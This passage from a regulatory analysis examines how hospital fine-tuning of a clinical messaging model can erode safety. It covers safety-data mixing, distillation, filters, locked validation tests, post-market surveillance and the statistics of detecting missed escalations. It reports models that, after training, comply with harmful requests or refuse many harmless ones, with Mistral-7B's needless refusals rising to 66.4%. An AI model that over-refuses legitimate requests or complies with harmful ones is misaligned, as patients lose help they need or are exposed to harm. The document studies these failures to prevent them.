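The simplest safeguard is to add safety examples to the training data, such as warning-sign messages with correct replies. Shi and colleagues varied the share of such examples while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 38.0% of test questions when trained with no safety examples, 55.6% when they made up half the data, and 74.7% when they made up all of it. Its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers marked against physicians' criteria, were 19.9%, 21.3% and 19.8% respectively.

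A moderate share of safety examples therefore did not reduce medical skill. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, treat some trade-off as fundamental, but in their theory it depends partly on how similar the data are. Shi and colleagues' safety examples were good medical answers rather than bare refusals, which may explain why medical skill did not fall.

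Safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, mixing 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000 task examples. Mistral-7B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 52.1% before this training to 1.0% after it, but its refusal of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Its task scores were about the same as without the safety examples.

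They also tried distillation, which trains the model to reproduce its original outputs on the safety examples instead of copying supplied answers:

loss = task loss + α × average of (new score − original score)²

The scores are the numbers a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities, and α sets their weight. With distillation alone, Mistral-7B refused only 18.1% of harmless requests but complied with 46.7% of harmful ones, because the original model was also unsafe. Llama-3-8B, which was safer to begin with, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% originally and 38.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The authorised assistant already escalates correctly 98% of the time, so distillation suits it better.

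#### Limiting how far the weights move

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to each weight in proportion to how much the model's safety behaviour depends on that weight. It did poorly in *Unforgotten Safety*. Llama-2-7B still complied with 44.8% of harmful requests after training on maths, and the penalty cut its coding score from 20.7% to 8.5% when it was trained on code.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, restrict the direction of movement instead:

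1. The software uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which small changes to the adapter affect safety most.
2. At each training step, it removes most or all of the part of the gradient that points in those directions.
3. After training, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If refusals have fallen by more than 5% of their original rate, it adds a short round of safety training.

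Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on medicine, law and code in turn. The model's safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 without protection, to 64.8 with 10% safety data and to 85.2 with their method. Nobody measured escalation, and other researchers doubt that safety has directions of its own. The manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the experiment on its own assistant before relying on the method.

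#### Restoring safety afterwards

Developers can also repair the trained weights directly, as Zhao and colleagues did with Lingshu-7B. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small clinical assistant whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after training on 8,000 consultations, while its medical accuracy held steady. A repair at one-fifth strength took 2.9 seconds and raised refusals to 72.0%. In a separate run, a full-strength repair cut refusals to 13.5% and the clinical score to 20.7%, so a careless repair can do more harm than the fine-tuning.

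Repairs may also fail on unfamiliar subjects. In *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), an established method, Safe LoRA, reduced the success rate of harmful requests only from 54.1% to 53.7%. The paper's own method reduced it to 10.5%. The model repaired this way had a knowledge score of 87.4, slightly below the 88.2 of a model trained with safety examples from the start. Under the plan, hospitals can't repair a model themselves, and any repaired model counts as a new version that must go through every test.

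#### Separate output filters

A filter outside the model can check each reply before the patient sees it. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical filter that checks for missing warnings about urgent conditions as well as harmful statements. The smallest version had an average F1 score of 82.3%, and the largest had 87.4%. F1 combines the share of unsafe replies the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

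Results on real patient messages are weaker. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, compared a filter's judgements with a physician's on 100 drafts from Stanford's health system. The filter found 58% of the broad types of error that the physician found, and 64% when it could also see up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. Past replies would help less at a hospital where staff often phone patients, because the written replies may leave out what was said by phone, and the filter could learn the same omissions as the model.

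A filter can also hide a loss of safety. The hospital's new version fails to escalate for 10 patients a day, compared with 4 for the authorised version. If a filter caught 64% of these failures, the new version would miss fewer than 4 patients a day and would look at least as safe as the authorised version without a filter. With the same filter, the authorised version would miss only 1 or 2. The tests therefore have to use the same filter on both versions.

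Strict filters also block many replies. *CareGuardAI* (2026) reports that a system for patient-facing answers blocked 61% of 200 replies without its controller and 0.5% when complete.

#### The cost to task performance

The table compares each safeguard with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Scores in different rows measure different things.

| Safeguard and trial | Safety result | Task score |
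|---|---|---|
| Distillation on safety examples, maths (*Unforgotten Safety*) | Harmful compliance 66.0% → 0.5% | 24.8 → 22.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, maths (*Unforgotten Safety*) | Harmful compliance 66.0% → 44.8% | 24.8 → 23.8 |
| Merging with the safe model, maths (*Unforgotten Safety*) | Harmful compliance 66.0% → 16.0% | 24.8 → 22.8 |
| Half safety examples, medicine (Shi and colleagues) | Safe replies 38.0% → 55.6% | 19.9 → 21.3 |
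| Restricted directions, three subjects (Guo and colleagues) | Safety score 43.6 → 85.2 | 62.7 → 61.4 |
| Repair at one-fifth strength, medicine (*SafeTune*) | Refusals 57.5% → 72.0% | 50.6 → 50.0 |

Most of these drops in task score are between zero and three points, which a hospital could probably accept. Needless refusals are the larger problem, and task scores don't measure them.

### The plan's retraining rules

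The manufacturer's software applies these rules, and the hospital can't change them:

- One training example in ten is a safety example. Half of these are warning-sign messages and half are harmless messages that resemble them.
- On the safety examples, the software trains the model by distillation from the authorised version.
- The learning rate is fixed. *AsFT* (2025) found that two methods based on safety examples worked only within a narrow range of learning rates.
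- Every 1,000 steps, the software runs 200 warning-sign messages and stops if the model fails more than 12. This catches only large losses, but it saves the cost of a full test.

The even split in the first rule is a compromise. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50%, Mistral-7B's refusal rate for harmless requests on the harder test fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but its compliance rate for harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

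### The locked test and its pass marks

The manufacturer keeps a test of 13,000 messages that no hospital can see and replaces a third of the messages every year. Hospitals learn only which measures they passed or failed. The hospital's own clinicians also grade replies to 2,000 local messages.

A new version must meet every pass mark:

- On the local messages, it gives more acceptable replies than the authorised version, by more than chance would explain.
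- On each of five safety measures, the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below 2 percentage points.
- It gives no dangerous reply to any of 3,000 messages from patients who may be suicidal.

Each of the five safety measures is tested on 2,000 messages. Under the assumptions used earlier for test sizes, an equally safe version would pass all five about 90% of the time.

Suppose the data checks miss many of the replies where staff phoned the patient, and the hospital's new version does as badly on escalation as it did before.

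| Measure | Authorised version → new version | Largest likely loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable local replies | 84% → 88% | None | Pass |
| Correct escalation | 98% → 95% | 4.0 points | Fail |
| False escalation | 2.0% → 1.5% | 0.2 points | Pass |
| Staying in scope | 98.5% → 98.0% | 1.1 points | Pass |
| Needless refusals | 1.0% → 1.0% | 0.5 points | Pass |
| Asking for missing facts | 94.0% → 93.5% | 1.4 points | Pass |
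| Dangerous replies to suicidal patients | 0 → 0 | None seen | Pass |

The manufacturer refuses the release. The interval for the loss of escalation runs from 2.0 to 4.0 points, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 patients a year who wouldn't get the advice they need. If the plan had averaged the five safety measures, the loss would have been 0.7 points and the version would have passed. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) similarly argues that training methods should limit the rate of safety regressions rather than the average safety loss.

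### What the hospital could do next

The hospital keeps using the authorised version, so its patients are no worse off. It can't ask for a lower pass mark or a second test of the same version, unless an investigation finds a fault unrelated to the plan. The manufacturer reads the new failures and tells the hospital what kind they are (for example, that most concern leg pain and breathlessness) without revealing the messages.

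The hospital's best option is to correct its data. Its clinicians search for replies about those symptoms, add the missing advice and train a new adapter from the authorised version. Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, finding a model's weak areas and generating new training data for them. Over five rounds, the model's accuracy on emergency-care questions rose from 41.0% to 61.6%. In the last two rounds, however, the model became slightly worse in some ethical scenarios, which the researchers attribute to a lack of new data for them. The hospital must therefore repeat the whole test on the corrected version, not only the part on escalation.

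The plan allows each hospital three attempts a year. A version whose true loss of escalation was exactly 2 points would have a 2.5% chance of passing that measure, but if a hospital tried three such versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 7%.

### Release, rollback and notice

If a version passes, an employee of the manufacturer reviews the results and signs the adapter with a digital key. The assistant runs only signed adapters, so the hospital can't install a version that failed. Each release gets a number, such as 2.1-H07-03, that identifies the authorised version, the hospital and the adapter.

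The authorised version stays on the hospital's machines. Either the hospital or the manufacturer can order a rollback, which switches the adapter off. Before release, staff receive a notice that describes what changed and gives the new version's result on every measure. The labelling also tells patients that the assistant has been adapted to their hospital and may answer differently from before. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) includes an example model card (a short standard description of a model), which the manufacturer could use as a template for its 40 site descriptions.

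The plan's last part, the Impact Assessment, links each risk to its controls. For a missed blood clot, the controls are the data checks, the distillation, the pass mark for escalation and the rollback.

### Whether the manufacturer can delegate training

A manufacturer can hire others to do part of its work, but it stays responsible for the result. As its contractor, the hospital would need written procedures, trained staff, records and audits. Unlike most contractors, the hospital would also be a paying customer, so the manufacturer may hesitate to discipline it.

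The case for delegation is that the hospital does very little. It selects the data, corrects flagged replies, grades local messages and starts the run. Hospital staff already calibrate many devices by following the manufacturer's instructions, and this doesn't make them manufacturers. The comparison is imperfect because calibration, unlike fine-tuning, has a known correct result.

Delegation seems defensible as long as the software enforces the limits and the manufacturer controls release. If the hospital could change the learning rate or install an unsigned adapter, the manufacturer would be responsible for a process it didn't control. The FDA's guidance neither accepts nor rules out this arrangement, so the manufacturer should discuss it with the agency before applying. In the EU, the plan couldn't yet replace a notified body's review under the MDR.

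### Whether local data are specific enough

The FDA expects a plan to describe "specific, planned device modifications". The manufacturer can specify the adapter, the training method and the required results in advance, but it can't know what 100,000 future replies will contain. The FDA's ventilator example supports the manufacturer's case because it allows retraining on data that a manufacturer doesn't yet have.

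The evidence suggests that the plan should not leave the choice of fine-tuning data open. In Shi and colleagues' trial, changing only the mix of data raised the share of safe replies from 38.0% to 74.7%. Nakao and Takemoto found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe, and they concluded that preserving safety takes deliberate design.

The plan should therefore be specific enough to state the permitted subjects, the minimum share of messages that describe warning signs, and the share of those messages that must have replies containing correct advice. Even then, the FDA might first authorise the plan for a few named hospitals whose data the manufacturer has already examined.

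### Who pays for 40 validations

Clinicians would need about 217 hours to grade 13,000 replies at a minute each. If an AI grader marks the replies first and clinicians read only those whose marks changed, they would have about 1,600 replies to read, which would take about 26 hours. This estimate assumes that the grader is wrong 9% of the time and that 5% of results on the five safety measures actually change. The grader would still miss some real failures, so clinicians should also check a random sample of the remaining replies.

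Two tests a year for each of 40 hospitals take about 2,100 hours of reading. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $316,000 a year, or $7,900 per hospital. Writing the original 13,000 test messages at five minutes each takes another 1,080 hours. A company with 40 hospital customers can afford this, mainly because all 40 share one test.

The hospital's own share of the work is harder to reduce. Grading both versions' replies to 2,000 local messages takes about 67 hours each time, on top of at least 50 hours of checking data. A small hospital may reasonably decide that shorter letters aren't worth the time.

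The manufacturer could charge for each attempt, which would give hospitals a reason to clean their data first. It should charge the same whether the version passes or fails, since a fee paid only for successful releases would reward lenient testing.

### If patient data can't leave the hospital

If the hospital trains the model on its own machines, the manufacturer still has to test the result without showing the hospital the test. The simplest way is for the hospital to send the adapter to the manufacturer. The adapter contains no patient records as such, but it might reveal some of their contents, because language models can memorise parts of their training text. The hospital would need to test for this before sending the adapter.

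Alternatively, the manufacturer could encrypt its test, send it to the hospital and run it in a protected part of the processor that the hospital's staff can't read. Only the replies would leave the hospital, after software had searched them for patients' details. This protects both sides better but requires special hardware and more setup work. With either method, the local messages stay at the hospital, so the manufacturer must trust the hospital's clinicians to grade them honestly. The safety measures don't depend on that trust, because the manufacturer grades them itself.

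### Two alternatives

The manufacturer could do all the training itself, which fits the FDA's guidance much better. One experienced team would see the data from all 40 hospitals and could notice that the same kind of omission kept causing failures. The manufacturer would need access to patient data, though, and would still have to test 40 versions.

It could avoid most of that testing by training a single adapter on checked replies from many hospitals. That adapter would need only one validation, and document retrieval could supply each hospital's clinics and phone numbers. Hospitals would lose some of their house style, but a prompt could restore part of it.

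The other alternative is to forbid customer training and rely on prompts and retrieval alone. For factual questions, this may work better. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% on emergency-care questions after five rounds of fine-tuning and 91.2% with retrieval. Those were exam questions with known answers, which suit retrieval better than patients' messages do. The manufacturer would still have to test the prompts and documents.

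The hospital in the example wants shorter and more local answers, so a prompt and retrieval are the sensible first choice. If they fail, training by the manufacturer is easier to justify to a regulator than training by the hospital. Delegated training makes most sense where data can't leave the hospital and patients have a need that the authorised version doesn't meet, such as a local dialect it often misunderstands.

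## Surveillance after release

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of evidence on a device's safety once people are using it. It should catch problems that pre-release tests missed. When a hospital fine-tunes a model without a change control plan, surveillance may be the only outside check on the new version. Most of the evidence comes from reports of patient harm and the manufacturer's own checks of the device's performance.

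### Reports of harm in the United States

US reporting duties concern individual events. The table combines the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* with the regulation's text from FindLaw, a legal website.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
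| Manufacturer | Any of these, if the public needs protection from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals also send the FDA an annual summary. They don't have to report malfunctions, so if a nurse notices a missing warning before it harms a patient, the FDA may never hear of it. Nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices have none. A group practice could therefore use the message assistant for years without having to report anything.

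The deadlines run from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event. Under *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a hospital becomes aware when its medical staff obtain information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. A manufacturer must act on such information from any source, according to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, so an email from a patient's relative could be enough. But these rules don't generally require anyone to look for events that nobody has mentioned.

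A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report the action to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. Many such actions are recalls, and for software the correction may be an update. If the message assistant's manufacturer ordered a rollback because one hospital's adapter missed blood clots, it would have to report the rollback. The hospital would have to report switching off its own adapter only if the hospital counted as a manufacturer.

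The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device after release, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It can do this for a class II or III device whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, which probably includes the message assistant. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and begin surveillance within 15 months. A hospital that retrained its copy of the assistant twice a year could install two new versions before the study began.

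Without such an order, most manufacturers of 510(k) devices must collect complaints and other feedback, but no general rule requires them to sample a device's outputs. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 includes advice on managing performance after release, which isn't binding and is separate from the mandatory reports.

### European surveillance duties

EU law requires manufacturers to look for problems more actively. Under the MDR, every manufacturer needs a surveillance plan that sets out which data it will collect, how it will analyse them and which results would make it reassess the device's risks. Manufacturers must also write periodic safety update reports at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. These reports compare the evidence from use with the original assessment of benefits and risks. The notified body evaluates each report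 for class III devices.

A serious incident is one that led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. A missed blood clot could be reportable even if the patient went to hospital anyway. The manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

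Trend reporting is the European duty best suited to a fine-tuned model, because it concerns how often problems occur. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side-effects if the rise could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and observation period in its surveillance plan. It is unclear whether warnings missed at a known rate count as an expected side-effect, which could be tracked as a trend, or whether each miss is a possible serious incident. Either way, the manufacturer would need separate figures for each hospital's version.

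The MDR places surveillance duties on manufacturers and requires member states to encourage health professionals and patients to report suspected serious incidents. Some countries go further. Germany, for example, requires professional users to report them. The MDR doesn't require a hospital that makes its own device under Article 5(5) to write periodic safety reports.

From August 2028, the AI Act will add duties designed for software. The provider will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, which it can do as part of its MDR surveillance. The system will have to automatically log events that help identify risks or a substantial modification. Hospitals that use the system will have to monitor it according to the instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. For medical devices, the Act requires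 incident reports to authorities only for breaches of fundamental rights, so reports of missed blood clots will still go through the MDR.

The logging duty could be most useful for tracking fine-tuned models. If the log recorded a fingerprint of the model's weights with each reply, an investigator could tell which version produced it.

Great Britain's surveillance rules, in force since June 2025, use the same 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines and also require trend reporting, so they make little difference here.

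### What the reports on AI devices contain

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app. These products aren't necessarily worse than others, because their makers may report more diligently and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device.

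About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Only two recorded a death, and the details did not point to the device as the cause in either case. Another report recorded an injury after a heart analysis gave a false negative result, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

Two reports, about a patient-monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients, resemble a missed escalation. A missing alert is easier to notice, though, than a missing sentence in an otherwise helpful reply.

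Many reports also lacked basic information, and those on AI devices lacked more of it than reports on devices overall.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for 510(k) devices without AI. The reports can't show whether AI devices are safer or people are less likely to notice when they fail.

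*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE with safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices, 52 appeared in MAUDE and 43 had been recalled. Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. Devices that appeared in both sources had the highest recall rate, at 8 out of 16.

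However, 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. But other evidence, perhaps the manufacturers' own testing, probably prompted many of these recalls. A version that exists only at one hospital wouldn't get that testing.

### How a fine-tuned version escapes notice

Suppose a patient at the fictional hospital writes about a swollen calf and gets a reply that only reschedules an appointment. Three days later the patient arrives by ambulance with a blood clot in the lung. The emergency doctor sees someone who sought help late, which is common, and has no reason to ask about the message. To report the failure, someone would have to open the message history, notice the missing advice and connect it with the clot. Staff at a different hospital might not be able to see the messages at all.

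Even someone who read the exchange might not suspect that the model had changed. The authorised version misses about 4 warning signs a day, so one miss is consistent with its normal performance. Babic and colleagues give a similar example, in which a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease. One healthy patient is consistent with that estimate, since each patient has a 20% chance of being healthy. If only 30 of the 100 have the disease, the device is clearly miscalibrated, but no report about a single patient would show it.

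If someone does file a report, it will probably identify the product but not the weights. The standard form has fields such as brand, model, serial number and unique device identifier. A copy that a hospital has trained itself still has the identifier of the version the hospital bought, so the report would count against the authorised version. Outsiders couldn't easily sort the reports by hospital either, because the FDA generally keeps the names of reporting hospitals confidential. A release number such as 2.1-H07-03 would solve much of this problem if the software added it to each report automatically.

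The manufacturer may be unable to investigate because the model runs on the hospital's machines and the messages are confidential. It might also argue that it has no duty to report on the fine-tuned version, since manufacturers report on devices they market and the hospital made this one.

The hospital would then be both the user and the manufacturer. The reporting rules have a practitioner exemption like the one for registration. If that exemption covered the hospital, the hospital would not have to report as a manufacturer. As a user, it would have to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which is itself. Only deaths would have to be reported to the FDA.

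Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant updates to training data and substantial changes in how customers use a device. These reports would cover only the fine-tuning that manufacturers know about. Covering the rest would require giving hospitals the same duty or having the software alert the manufacturer when its weights change.

### How long it takes to detect missed escalations

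A hospital can find missed escalations without waiting for harm by having clinicians read a sample of replies. Of the fictional hospital's 2,000 daily messages, the authorised version misses warning signs in 4 (0.2%) and the fine-tuned version in 10 (0.5%). A clinician who read 20 randomly chosen messages and their replies each day, which takes about 20 minutes, would find a miss every 25 days on average with the authorised version and every 10 days with the fine-tuned version.

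After 100 days, the clinician will have read 2,000 exchanges. The expected number of misses among them is 4 with the authorised version and 10 with the new one, but the actual number varies by chance. The probability of finding exactly k misses when the expected number is λ is approximately

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events. If the hospital raises the alarm when it finds 8 or more misses, its false-alarm rate is about 5%, the probability of finding that many when λ is 4. Its chance of detecting the loss is 78%, the same probability when λ is 10. By the time the hospital has that chance of detection, the new version will have missed about 600 more warning signs than the authorised version would have. After 30 days, with the false-alarm rate still at or below 5%, the chance of detection would be only 35%.

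Reading only the messages that contain warning signs is much faster. The miss rate among them rises from 2% to 5%, so reviewing 200 of them gives the same expected counts, 4 misses at the old rate and 10 at the new one.

| What clinicians read | Reviews a day | Days needed | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 20 | 100 | 600 |
| Random messages | 200 | 10 | 60 |
| Warning-sign messages, all identified | 20 | 10 | 60 |
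| Warning-sign messages, half of the misses overlooked | 20 | 18 | About 110 |

The last row matters because software would have to find the warning-sign messages, and it might overlook the same unusual wording as the assistant. In this example, the software selects 180 of the 200 warning-sign messages each day but only half of those the assistant gets wrong. The clinicians then need 360 reviews. If the software overlooked every message the assistant got wrong, the clinicians would never find a miss. The hospital should therefore also keep reading some randomly chosen messages.

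Clinicians can use a sequential test instead of waiting for a fixed date. They update a running score after every review and raise the alarm as soon as it crosses a limit. With similar error rates, this would detect the loss from random messages after roughly 60 days on average. Repeating the ordinary test every day is not a good substitute, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

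Fine-tuning prevents hospitals from pooling their evidence. If 40 hospitals used the same faulty version and each reviewed 20 random messages a day, they would reach 2,000 reviews in two and a half days. With 40 different versions, each hospital has to collect its own 2,000, which takes 100 days. Pooling results from different versions could even hide a fault. If the miss rate rose to 0.5% at one hospital and stayed at 0.2% at the other 39, the average would rise only to 0.2075%.

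Waiting for reports of harm would be slower still. Suppose one in 50 missed warning signs leads to serious harm, and someone connects one in ten of those cases with the assistant. Over 100 days, the authorised version would lead to an average of 0.8 reports and the new version to 2. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

### The FDA's consultations on monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA asked companies, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) noted that developers mostly evaluate these devices with past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency was most interested in methods already in use on a large scale. Its questions covered

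- the measures and data sources that people use;
- the balance between expert review and automated monitoring;
- the signs that should trigger a closer investigation, and the response to a decline;
- the effects of users' behaviour on performance;
- the practical obstacles, including patient privacy.

The FDA listed several causes of changing performance, such as new clinical practices, different patients and changes in input data, but it didn't list retraining by a customer.

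In its August 2026 discussion paper, quoted by Innolitics, the FDA is "considering whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible methods.

**Re-benchmarking** means repeating the tests used at authorisation to see whether the device still passes them. For fine-tuning, it works best when a change of weights triggers it. A fixed schedule is less safe because, if the assistant were tested only every three months, a version installed just after one test could miss about 540 extra warning signs before the next. Innolitics has proposed nightly tests with artificial data for each site, which could reduce the wait between tests to a day. But clinicians couldn't grade so many replies, so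 the hospital would depend on an automated grader.

**Clinician review** of real messages and replies, the method used in the calculation above, would show how the assistant handles real patients' wording, but it is slow to reveal a change in something rare.

**Drift monitoring** uses software to watch for changes in the device's performance, inputs or outputs. For example, the hospital could count how many replies advise urgent care. If the assistant wrongly escalates 2% of harmless messages, the authorised version gives this advice about 232 times a day and the new one about 226 times. If nothing else changed, the hospital could detect that difference in about five weeks without anyone reading a message. But a flu outbreak could easily change the count by more than six a day. The count is a useful early signal that takes little work, but clinicians would still have to find out what caused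 a change.

### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

Innolitics argues most enthusiastically for replacing some of the evidence required before release with monitoring afterwards. It says that a study before release measures one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It adds that studies cost money before a product has earned any, and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has suggested a "90/10 premarket-to-postmarket split" of the evidence. It is unclear whether the 90% would be collected before or after release, but Innolitics clearly wants to shift the burden towards monitoring. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, as it does with automated graders.

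Customer fine-tuning strengthens the case for collecting evidence after release, because a study done before release can't cover a version that doesn't exist yet. MedTech Dive quotes Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who welcomes the FDA's focus on monitoring because current standards are "looser than they should be". The FDA is already trying a form of the exchange in the pilot that Limbic joined.

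The main objection is that patients are exposed to the fault until the hospital finds it. In the calculation above, about 600 more warning signs go unanswered before the hospital has a good chance of noticing. For rarer dangers, the delay can be just as long even with complete review. Suppose the assistant receives two messages a day from patients who may be suicidal and gives a dangerous reply to 0.5% of them. Clinicians who read every reply would find the first dangerous one after 100 days on average, and a patient would already have received it.

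Weak evidence links clinical performance studies before release to fewer recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without such a study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, devices with missing information about studies had an estimated recall rate 39% higher than devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 252% higher.

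The FDA may also lack the power to enforce the exchange. The agency has not settled whether its existing authority is sufficient, and Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new powers. The answer could depend on the type of application, since the FDA can already make surveillance a special control for a De Novo device. Lenz notes that existing guidance allows some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness to be resolved with data collected after release, but that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

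It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on updates from companies. Owens considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but says this is "not always happening". A vendor monitoring a fine-tuned model would need the hospital's messages, and a hospital doing so would need the vendor's tests.

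Accepting less evidence before release in return for monitoring afterwards is easiest to justify when only real use can resolve the uncertainty, such as whether patients follow the assistant's advice. But the hospital can test for a loss of escalation in advance. Grading both versions' replies to 2,000 test messages takes about 67 hours, while random review after release could take 100 days to find the fault and would expose patients to it in the meantime. If the FDA accepts less evidence before release, it could still require a safety test for every new set of weights and an automatic return to the authorised version when monitoring raises an alarm.

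## General-purpose models underneath clinical products

Under device law, a product's purpose determines whether it is a device, how risky regulators consider it and what the manufacturer has to test. A general-purpose model has no single purpose on which to base these decisions. Regulators can ask whether the message assistant escalates often enough, because part of its purpose is to tell patients when to seek care. That question makes less sense for the 8-billion-parameter model underneath, since most of that model's users want it to write advertisements or computer code.

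US law treats the developer of a general-purpose model used in a clinical product roughly like a sensor supplier. Component makers generally don't have to register with the FDA, and the manufacturer of the finished device has to control what it buys. ISO 13485, the quality standard that the US rules now incorporate, tells manufacturers to choose and monitor suppliers according to risk. Where applicable, they must also get the supplier's written agreement to notify them before making changes that affect the agreed requirements. A sensor supplier that wants the business will sign such an agreement, but a small medical software company has little chance of negotiating one with a model developer that has millions of customers.

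Device law applies even less when people ask a chatbot medical questions directly. In *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, McCarty (2026) wrote that generative AI had largely avoided FDA regulation so far, but that professional use of OpenAI's new ChatGPT Health could change this. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health. It also quotes Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, who wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

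If the FDA regulated models by what they can do rather than by their intended use, it would have to cover nearly every general-purpose model, because nearly all of them can answer medical questions. The agency has neither the staff nor a clear legal mandate for that. But as long as it regulates by intended use, the model's developer, which knows the most about it, will usually have no duties under device law.

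### When the developer changes the base model

A LoRA adapter, BA, is a correction to one particular set of weights, W, and the tuned model calculates with W + BA. If the developer replaces W with a new version, W′, and the host keeps the old adapter, the model calculates with W′ + BA, a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

Suppose the fictional hospital's assistant ran on a hosted model, and an update lowered the model's own escalation rate by one percentage point, a drop the developer might consider acceptable. In the table, the hospital's adapter is assumed to cut the odds of a correct escalation by the same factor, about 2.6, on both versions.

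| Version | Correct escalation | Odds | Missed warning signs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 49 to 1 | 4 |
| Original model with adapter | 95% | 19 to 1 | 10 |
| Updated model | 97% | 32 to 1 | 6 |
| Updated model with adapter | 92.6% | 12.5 to 1 | 15 |

The update alone lowers the score by one point and the adapter alone by three, but together they lower it by more than five. In a real model, the two changes might partly cancel out or interact even more badly. The hospital couldn't find out which had happened by testing each change separately.

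Hosts usually avoid this by pinning each tuned model to a fixed version of the base. Pinning fixes the weights but not necessarily everything around them. Hall Render note that a foundation model can also affect a product through its refusals, content policies and output format. If the host tightened its policy on self-harm, for example, the assistant might start refusing messages from patients who hint at an overdose, even though the weights hadn't changed.

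Providers also retire pinned versions. When OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, customers who had fine-tuned them had to train again on a newer model. A medical device manufacturer in that position has to pick a new base model, train an adapter, which is quick compared with the other steps, repeat the safety tests and possibly file a new 510(k). The FDA's target for reviewing a 510(k) is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. With three months' notice, the manufacturer could easily have to choose between withdrawing the product and releasing an update without review.

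Once a hospital has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them, but the hospital doesn't get improvements automatically. If the developer releases a version that escalates more reliably, the hospital must train and test a new adapter to benefit from it, and many hospitals will put that off.

### When the customer undoes documented safety work

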